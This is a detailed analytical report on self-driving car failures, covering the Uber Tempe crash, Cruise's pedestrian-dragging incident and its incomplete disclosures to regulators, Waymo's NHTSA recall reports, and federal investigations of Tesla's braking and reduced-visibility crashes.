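Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with City Safety left on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo when each system should take priority. It had also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. If the limit on braking itself stayed at 7 metres per second squared, those changes alone would have cut the impact speed in Tempe to about 22 mph, by the same rough method as before.

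Uber's new prediction software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road even away from a crosswalk. Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, using the recorded surroundings and the woman's known positions. According to the company, the software recognised her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact would have occurred, predicted that she would cross, began braking with more than 4 seconds left, and avoided the collision.

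Uber ran that simulation itself, on software it had changed after studying this crash. The result is good evidence that the changes fixed this case, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where a false alarm is less dangerous than at 45 mph and the car has more time to check what it has detected.

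### Did the software "ignore" her?

In 2018, long before the NTSB finished its work, the technology news site The Information reported that software set to ignore objects on the road had probably caused the crash. It explained that such software can disregard false positives, "such as a plastic bag floating over a road". Uber executives believed they had tuned theirs to react less to such objects, and one source said "the tuning went too far, and the car didn’t react fast enough".

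Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, compared the early reports with the NTSB's findings in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* and gave the reports a poor score. In the discussion under the post, he argued that the account of plastic bags described the wrong mechanism. A filter for bags, birds or exhaust classifies a particular detection as harmless. Uber's software tracked the woman as something in another lane, then treated her as a real obstacle once she was in the car's lane, and never classified her as harmless. Action suppression then delayed hard braking for every emergency, real or false, which Templeton did not consider a way of filtering out false alarms. He had suggested to the reporter that there might have been a misunderstanding, but the reporter disputed this.

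A reader defended the article in the same discussion, pointing out that it claimed only that Uber had tuned the system to react less, not that the software had classified her as a false alarm. That fits the NTSB's account, since Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms. The reader thought a pause of 100 to 300 milliseconds might be sensible when an obstacle appears unexpectedly, but that a full second was far too long. At 43 mph, a car travels 2 to 6 metres during the shorter pauses and 19 metres during the full second.

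The main failure was in prediction, and Templeton's argument about what caused the crash is more convincing than the reader's. The reader also conceded that the collision was probably inevitable by the time the pause began, which is consistent with the estimates above, at least for a car that kept to Uber's braking limits.

The article was right about the motive, though, and the software did ignore her in one sense that neither of them dwelt on. It labelled her "other" for a full second from 5.2 seconds before impact, and again several times afterwards. While she had that label, the software discarded her whenever she was outside the car's path. It did so because it did not know what she was or where she might be going, which had nothing to do with plastic bags.

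### San Francisco: losing someone who had been tracked correctly

Cruise's car initially did better than Uber's. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Most public information about the crash comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) with a California regulator. The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined what Cruise told officials, and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through the report and annex into one.

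The robotaxi began tracking the pedestrian, correctly labelled, 38 seconds before it hit her. After the light turned green for the cars, she walked into the far crosswalk against the signal and crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. During that time, the robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it correctly predicted that she would have left its lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that speeding up was still a mistake, because California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care, and because the extra speed took away time that the car later needed.

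She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software checked such paths only for conflicts with its own route, so it did not react to a possible collision between two other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and its driver later fled.

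Within a second of that first impact, the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then it was also detecting "occupied space" ahead, and it assumed that the unidentified object might be a vulnerable person. Uber's software had made almost the opposite assumption about objects in its "other" class. The robotaxi sent brake and steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact, too late to slow it by more than half a mile an hour, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

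Exponent calculated that a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The pedestrian landed at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly to avoid her. It took about half a second to react, and in that time it covered 4.4 of the 6.5 metres to her. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, treats this delay as part of the wider tradeoff between avoiding phantom braking and reacting quickly. He accepts that some delay may be unavoidable but thinks even a slightly faster response would have reduced her injuries.

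Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her, but that is hard to reconcile with its own figures. At that moment the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Braking at 0.44 g, its average after the impact, it would have stopped in about 7 metres.

The conclusion makes more sense for a human driver, whom Exponent expected to need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison, crediting the robotaxi with superhuman confidence when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, then excusing it for doing no better than a person when something goes wrong.

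### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi's front wheel ran over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped at 1.78 seconds. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

The Cruise software's response to a collision depended partly on where it estimated the car had been hit. The collision system estimated this from the tracked object's position just before contact. By then, the car's own body blocked most of the woman from the lidar, which detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, and the recorded track did not match her real position. The software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

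A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, so even this response should have kept it still. But Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Based on its description, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

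The software made this decision because it was wrong about the pedestrian's position. Losing the pedestrian label did not contribute, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. A system can therefore assume it has hit a person and still drive over them if it is wrong about where they are.

Her feet and lower legs were visible in the robotaxi's left side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them, and it did not recognize that a person was under the car. It registered her body only through its effect on the wheels. The traction control reacted to the resistance 3.8 seconds after impact. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation had drifted so far from the others' that the system flagged a suspected fault in the car's ability to drive. This made the car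 slow down, and it stopped at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could not have prevented the dragging, because the car set off without waiting for them. It did ask for help, and they were connected within about five seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the quick pull-over because of public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic, though this reason does not appear in the published investigation. He recommends that a car stay put after hitting an unidentified object until a person has checked the scene. He also wants the software to account for people it is no longer tracking, since someone who was a few feet away a moment ago is probably still there.

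### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineer worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew by morning, including people who would brief the authorities that day.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the connection kept failing, and by some accounts the presenter paused the video after the initial impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the complete video that afternoon.

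The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says Cruise showed it only the footage up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Either way, Cruise's staff again did not mention the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the dragging in the video and discussed it with the company the same day.

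Cruise's written reports to NHTSA had the same gap. The form asked for details before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's first report, filed by a paralegal the day after the crash, omitted the pull-over and the dragging. Its ten-day report also omitted them and stated that there were no updates. Cruise included the movement in its third report, in early November, after GM pressed it to do so. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, but Cruise's press staff meanwhile kept telling reporters that it had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew about the later movement.

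The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the omission. Cruise recalled 950 cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive had resigned and that the company had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. That finding calls for some caution because Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, the firm interviewed none of the officials who had been in the meetings, and the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission still had investigations open when it reported in January 2024.

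### Reading a log when the car misread the scene

Uber's log recorded several times a second where the system placed the woman, how it labeled her and what the car did, so investigators could establish the sequence of events. The NTSB could check part of the log against data from Volvo's own modules, which had recorded the car's movements just before and after the impact, and the two records agreed. But investigators could not have explained the crash from the log without Uber's account of the rules behind the labels.

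Even with that help, one step remained partly unexplained. The NTSB attributed the missing pedestrian label to the location, because the system's design did not account for jaywalkers. But the same software had a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so in principle it must have been able to apply the label there. The list of labels does not show what in the sensor data caused the classifier to output "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another.

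Cruise's log entries for the final seconds describe a side collision, a pull-over, a spinning wheel and a stop. They accurately record what the software calculated, but the software was wrong about what happened in the street. Someone who relied on those entries could conclude that the car had behaved as designed, and Cruise came close to doing so. Its staff prepared a statement for the meeting with NHTSA that they had "not identified a fault in AV response". They explained in their notes that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which the design permitted pulling over. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

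People discovered the error through evidence that did not depend on the car's tracking. The side camera had recorded the pedestrian's legs. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi. The engineer who posted the 3:45 a.m. message had noticed that the video from the car moved vertically. Investigators could correct the software's record only because the car had stored its camera images as well as the software's output, and because one camera happened to have her in view. If her legs had been out of sight, the log would have shown a wheel slipping for no apparent reason.

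The camera images can show that the software missed something visible, but not why. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained its software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. That is plausible, but testing it would require examining the training data or running the network on altered images, and neither can be done with a crash log alone.

The company also holds the evidence, which is another obstacle for outsiders. Uber's data went to a public agency that published its own timeline, but Cruise's went to Exponent, a consultant Cruise had hired. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, noted that Exponent was known for working with defendants and that its analysis was heavily redacted. Exponent said it could not guarantee the completeness of what Cruise had supplied and had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume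 that both parts of the report present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The redactions also prevent readers from checking the analysis behind the summary's finding that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The public version includes a section on how the robotaxi interpreted the Nissan's collision with the woman, but in the chapters on the robotaxi's own impact and on what it did next, the sections in the same position are blacked out, including their titles.

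## What Waymo's recall reports say about objects its cars failed to avoid

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their equipment must file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so a recall usually means a software update that it has already installed or is still writing. A June 2026 recall was its sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and two more followed in November. The reports, which Waymo writes itself, are only a few pages long, but they sometimes show at which step the software went wrong. Outsiders could otherwise learn this only from an investigation like the one in Tempe.

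### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
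- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the report, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. The software must have detected the pole to score it, so by Waymo's description, the software discarded the pole rather than missed it.

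The other conditions help explain how this error could go unnoticed. If the map had included a hard edge, the car would probably have kept clear of the pole whatever its score. The car could also have missed the pole by steering around a bin beside it. The software may therefore have scored many poles too low without the cars hitting them. If, for example, the other three conditions held at one wrongly scored pole in a thousand, there would be about one collision for every thousand such errors. Waymo gives no count of low scores in the report.

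Waymo changed both the software and the map. It says the map change ensured that the map met its own specifications near poles, which implies that the map of the alley had not. The report does not explain why a wooden pole scored low. The software may have mistaken it for something soft, such as a plant, or the score may have been unreliable for thin upright objects in general. The report's description fits both explanations, which would require different fixes.

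### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

In December 2023, also in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, towing a pickup backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

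In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have wrongly predicted the towed pickup's motion. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch".

The software had evidently detected the pickup, since it predicted a path for it. It may have expected the pickup to swing in behind the tow truck or to travel in the direction it was pointing, but Waymo does not say which path the software predicted. Waymo also does not explain why the cars failed to correct the prediction as they got closer and the pickup stayed where it was.

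The repeat collision behind the same truck within minutes suggests that the error was not a momentary glitch. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same error when they meet the same unusual object, whereas the same odd mistake by two human drivers would probably be a coincidence.

### Sixteen chains and gates

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them in a letter to Waymo, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine.

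Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, which covers almost every step between the sensors and the brakes. Taken literally, both explanations assume that the software detected something, but the wording is too loose to rule out complete misses. A chain across a driveway is thin and may reflect few laser pulses, so a detector could easily miss it. A gate is much larger, and a car might recognise it but misjudge whether it was open. The recall could therefore cover several unrelated failures.

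Waymo released new software on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it on 26 December. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, and the report does not specify whether that car already had the update. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025.

### Floodwater and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on "higher speed roadways". The restriction to faster roads suggests that the software weighed the water against something else. Stopping is riskier in fast traffic than on a quiet street, so a threshold of the kind described earlier would require stronger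 evidence before the car stopped. But Waymo names no competing concern, and the report omits what happened to the car in the water.

Waymo's fullest explanation, in a recall over school buses, identifies the competing concern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopping or stopped for a school bus with flashing lights as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

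The rule about priority vehicles became dangerous only after engineers changed another part of the software, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the failure. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it installed an update in November 2025.

*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that NHTSA had opened a query into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A company can therefore give a detailed, believable explanation that accounts for only some of the failures.

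### Closed freeway lanes, before and after an update

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in which cars did not recognise the zones and drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes those entries to software that wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise that the lanes were under construction.

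The "and/or" covers two different failures. A car may fail to recognise a construction zone, which is a perception problem, or it may recognise the zone but enter it to avoid another hazard, which means the software is ranking the dangers wrongly. Waymo's June update addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

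The entries resumed in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. The day after that, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

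On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and, on 19 November, filed recall 26E086 for its whole fleet. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix and was only keeping its cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries.

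The June update did not cover every situation in which a car could enter a closed lane. The public descriptions do not show whether Waymo misunderstood the original failure or a different failure had the same result.

Waymo filed its other November recall after a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that the car had followed the officer's directions, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", apparently from the car's view. The software seems to have given too little weight to the officer's directions once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November.

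### Where each object was lost

The table groups the cases by Waymo's own descriptions. The vehicle counts cover all cars with the affected software or maps, and most of those cars never had a collision or violation of the kind described.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened to the object or hazard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 24E-013 | 444 | Recognised, but its motion mispredicted | Software, by January 2024 |
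| Utility pole, 24E-049 | 672 | Discarded after a low damage score | Software and map, by June 2024 |
| Chains and gates, 25E-034 | 1,212 | Unclear: faulty detection or faulty response | Software, by December 2024 |
| School buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | Recognised, then outweighed by concern about blocking a priority vehicle | Software, by November 2025 |
| Floodwater, 26E026 | 3,791 | Detected, but apparently outweighed by an unnamed concern | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix unfinished in May 2026 |
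| Construction zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | Not recognised in Phoenix; not recognised, outweighed or both in the Bay Area | Software and operating changes, by June 2026 |
| Closed lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | Poorly recognised and not avoided | No freeway driving; permanent fix unfinished in November 2026 |

The Phoenix construction zones are the only clear case of the software failing to recognise something. In most of the other cases, it detected the hazard but mishandled it. Recall reports may over-represent this kind of mishandling, because a low damage score or a wrong prediction leaves a log entry that an engineer can find, while a complete miss may leave none.

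### The empty cause field

NHTSA's form has a field headed "Description of the cause". None of Waymo's first six recall reports has a cause entered there. The reports on the pickup, the pole and the barriers have "NR", for "not reported", and the field is blank in the reports on school buses, floodwater and construction zones.

Waymo may have had an explanation even when it left the cause field empty. In the school bus report, the explanation appears a few lines higher, in the description of the defect. In the construction report, Waymo wrote that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the "root causes". It then resumed freeway driving, presumably because it thought it had identified and addressed them. Yet the cause is missing from both the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, before Waymo had described the remedy in detail, and the amended version of 2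 July.

NHTSA does not seem to require recall reports to state the cause of a failure. When it acknowledged Waymo's floodwater report, it required an amended version because the report lacked a final remedy. It listed no other unmet requirement.

The defect descriptions make up for some of this, but most of them describe what the software did without explaining why. Waymo discloses that the pole had a low score, but not what the score was, what cutoff it fell below or which features of the pole produced it. It also discloses that its software prioritized other freeway hazards over construction zones, but not what those hazards were or whether they were real. If they weren't, the false alarms may have been the more basic problem. The reports include no sensor data that would let an outsider check.

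### NHTSA's inquiry into collisions with visible objects

NHTSA had asked Waymo for such explanations. It opened an inquiry, PE24016, on 13 May 2024, eight days before the car in Phoenix hit the pole. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and had driven into construction zones and lanes for oncoming traffic.

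In June, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). The agency wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". For each incident, it asked for the causal factors, whether the car had detected an actual or potential collision, and whether any system was degraded at the time. It also asked for the "failure mechanism(s)" behind each type of behaviour, and how the software handled normally stationary objects that it detected as moving, such as something on a trailer. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,168 per violation per day if it did not respond promptly and fully, so NHTSA may well have explanations missing from the recall reports.

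NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025 without further action, citing its analysis of the available data and Waymo's recalls for the pole and the barriers (Shepardson, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). These reasons suggest that Waymo had reduced the risk, but they do not explain why its software had failed to avoid visible objects.

When NHTSA closed its inquiry, it had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes and one of a crash with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The three recall reports Waymo had filed by then describe 19 collisions. Unless the 109 include a great many duplicates, most of the crashes are not explained in any recall report. The inquiry covered parked vehicles and construction zones, but neither of the two recalls NHTSA cited concerned them. Waymo's first recall over construction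 zones came 11 months after the inquiry closed.

### How the failures compare with Waymo's crash rate

These failures are rare compared with how much Waymo's cars drive. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. It also says its technology greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to Claims Journal.

The recall reports do not contradict these claims. None of the 19 collisions in the 2024 and 2025 reports injured anyone. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously by February 2024 and passed 100 million in July 2025, so the 16 barrier collisions up to December 2024 occurred at a rate between one every 600,000 miles and one every 6 million.

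But the crash rate doesn't show why a car hit a particular object. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95% reduction leaves five. The rate would be the same whether other drivers ran into a Waymo car in all five or the software discarded its detection of a person in several of them.

A low rate cannot rule out a serious weakness either, because it combines two quantities:

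collisions per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a collision at each encounter.

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be much worse at avoiding one kind of object. Suppose Waymo's cars come up behind a pickup towed at an angle once every 50 million miles and hit it every time. That would cause about five collisions in 250 million miles, which would barely change the overall crash rate. The rate can also rise without any software change if the cars start to meet that object more often, for example when they begin using freeways.

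As the fleet drives more, even rare failures recur. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off, NHTSA noted that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. At that pace, a failure that occurs once in ten million miles would happen about every five weeks.

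## Federal investigations of Tesla: braking for nothing and missing what was there

Tesla's fleet is hundreds of times the size of Waymo's, and most of its cars depend on a driver to catch the software's mistakes. One NHTSA investigation, PE22002, concerned Teslas that slowed for nothing. Another, which began as PE24031 and continues as EA26002, concerns crashes in which Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on may have missed hazards in glare, fog or dust. In both, NHTSA looked back to mid-2021, when Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone.

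| | Unexpected braking | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2022 | October 2024 |
| Vehicles | 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, model years 2021 and 2022 | About 3.2 million cars with FSD, model years 2016 to 2026 |
| Systems | Adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and FSD | FSD |
| Reported conditions | Fast roads, often with sunshine and shadows | Sun glare, fog and airborne dust |
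| Known harm | No collisions identified | Nine crashes, one of them fatal |
| Status | Closed in June 2026 without a recall | Open |

### Slowing with nothing ahead

Complaints about unexpected braking began building up in November 2021. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the case, the agency had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the investigation. The final total, which included reports to Tesla and excluded duplicates, was 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars.

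Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowing. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that sounds a warning when it acts, was not involved.

NHTSA judged the hazard low because the slowing did not reduce the gap to a following vehicle enough to cause a collision. A rough calculation supports this for drivers who keep their distance. A car that loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds ends up about 13 metres behind where it would have been. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres. A driver half a second behind has only 16 metres, and less than 3 metres would remain if they did not slow down during those three seconds.

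Two fatal crashes in October 2025 fell outside the case because they involved 2020 cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how a Model 3 stopped completely in a live freeway lane in Florida and another did the same in Arizona. Both had driver assistance on, and other vehicles hit them. Tesla redacted its account of each crash. The cars may have reacted to a phantom obstacle or stopped because their drivers were not responding, so outsiders cannot count these crashes as unexpected braking. The crashes do show how much more dangerous a full stop is than the slowing NHTSA studied.

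Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaint numbers are a poor measure of how much. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with publicity, including news stories and the opening of its own investigation. The agency received 1,182 complaints in all. If the yearly figures count these complaints, about 800 arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023, and some of those may describe braking from before the updates. NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

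### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the second investigation after four crashes, which it described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA first defined the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to one part of the software, the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

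That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and six more incidents to examine. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash.

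NHTSA then reviewed Tesla's responses and found further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has not published how many such crashes there were or how many involved each failure. The difference matters for finding the cause, because an engineer can look at what changed in the image when FSD lost track of a vehicle, but has no such starting point if FSD never detected it.

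### How a car can fail to know that it cannot see

A camera pointed at a low sun still delivers images at the usual rate, so ordinary diagnostics detect no fault. If glare has washed out the outline of a car, the planner may receive the same information as on an empty road.

The car therefore needs a separate way to judge whether its images are good enough to trust. Tesla developed the degradation detection system for this purpose when it began moving to cameras alone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, names two versions of the system, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the training data, error counts and cutoff for each. These requests suggest that the versions are classifiers that learn from examples of poor visibility and respond when a score passes a threshold.

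Fog makes that judgement hard, because the road close to the car can look clear. How far the car needs to see depends on its speed. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to a warning and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 46 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 150 metres from 70 mph. At 70 mph, the warning has to come almost five seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. In fog that hides everything beyond 80 metres, the driver would have enough room to stop at 30 mph but far too little at 70 mph.

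Setting the cutoff for a warning involves the same kind of trade-off as setting the threshold for detecting an object. If a car warns drivers whenever the sun is low, they will learn to ignore the warnings, but a higher cutoff leaves more drivers unwarned when the cameras are nearly blind. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. One possible explanation is that there were too many unnecessary alerts, though Tesla has not said so publicly.

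Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it. The update apparently would not have changed the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concern about late or missing warnings covered both the original and updated systems.

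In its closing summary of the preliminary stage, NHTSA also noted Tesla's statement in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Making better use of the light that reaches the sensor could plausibly help with glare, but would probably do less in thick fog or dust, which scatter or block much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the camera.

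### Crashes missing from the count

The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that "data and labeling limitations" prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Neither has explained publicly which data or labels were limited.

Tesla can find these crashes by searching its records only if it recorded that a crash happened, that FSD was on and that visibility was poor. If each fact were recorded for 80% of the crashes, independently of the others, a search for all three would find only about 51% of them.

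The record of visibility could be especially misleading. If it came from the car's own degradation detector, a search would find the crashes in which the detector worked and miss those in which it failed, the ones NHTSA most needs. Tesla has not disclosed whether its labels work this way. Staff can check incidents individually, but this takes time. In the braking case, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla an extension partly to allow time for manual review of recorded incident data.

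Tesla has also reported some crashes several months or more after they happened, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of the delays, which Tesla attributed to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. The audit also checks for any earlier crashes that Tesla has still not reported.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

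The July letter contains 24 requests. For every relevant crash, NHTSA asks for the available video, the software version, the visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and a rendering of the path the car planned. It also asks for a recreation of what the driver's screen would have displayed. This material might let investigators distinguish vehicles that FSD lost track of from vehicles it never detected.

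Tesla also has to give the distances at which its cars can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It has to list the conditions in which FSD recognises poor visibility but keeps driving, those in which FSD hands over to the driver, and those FSD cannot recognise. The last part may be hard to answer, because a company can list only the conditions it has already discovered by other means.

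NHTSA also suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, the agency quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and it could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond promptly and fully. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, past software changes and efforts to reduce false alarms. As of early December 2026, no substantive answer appeared to be public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

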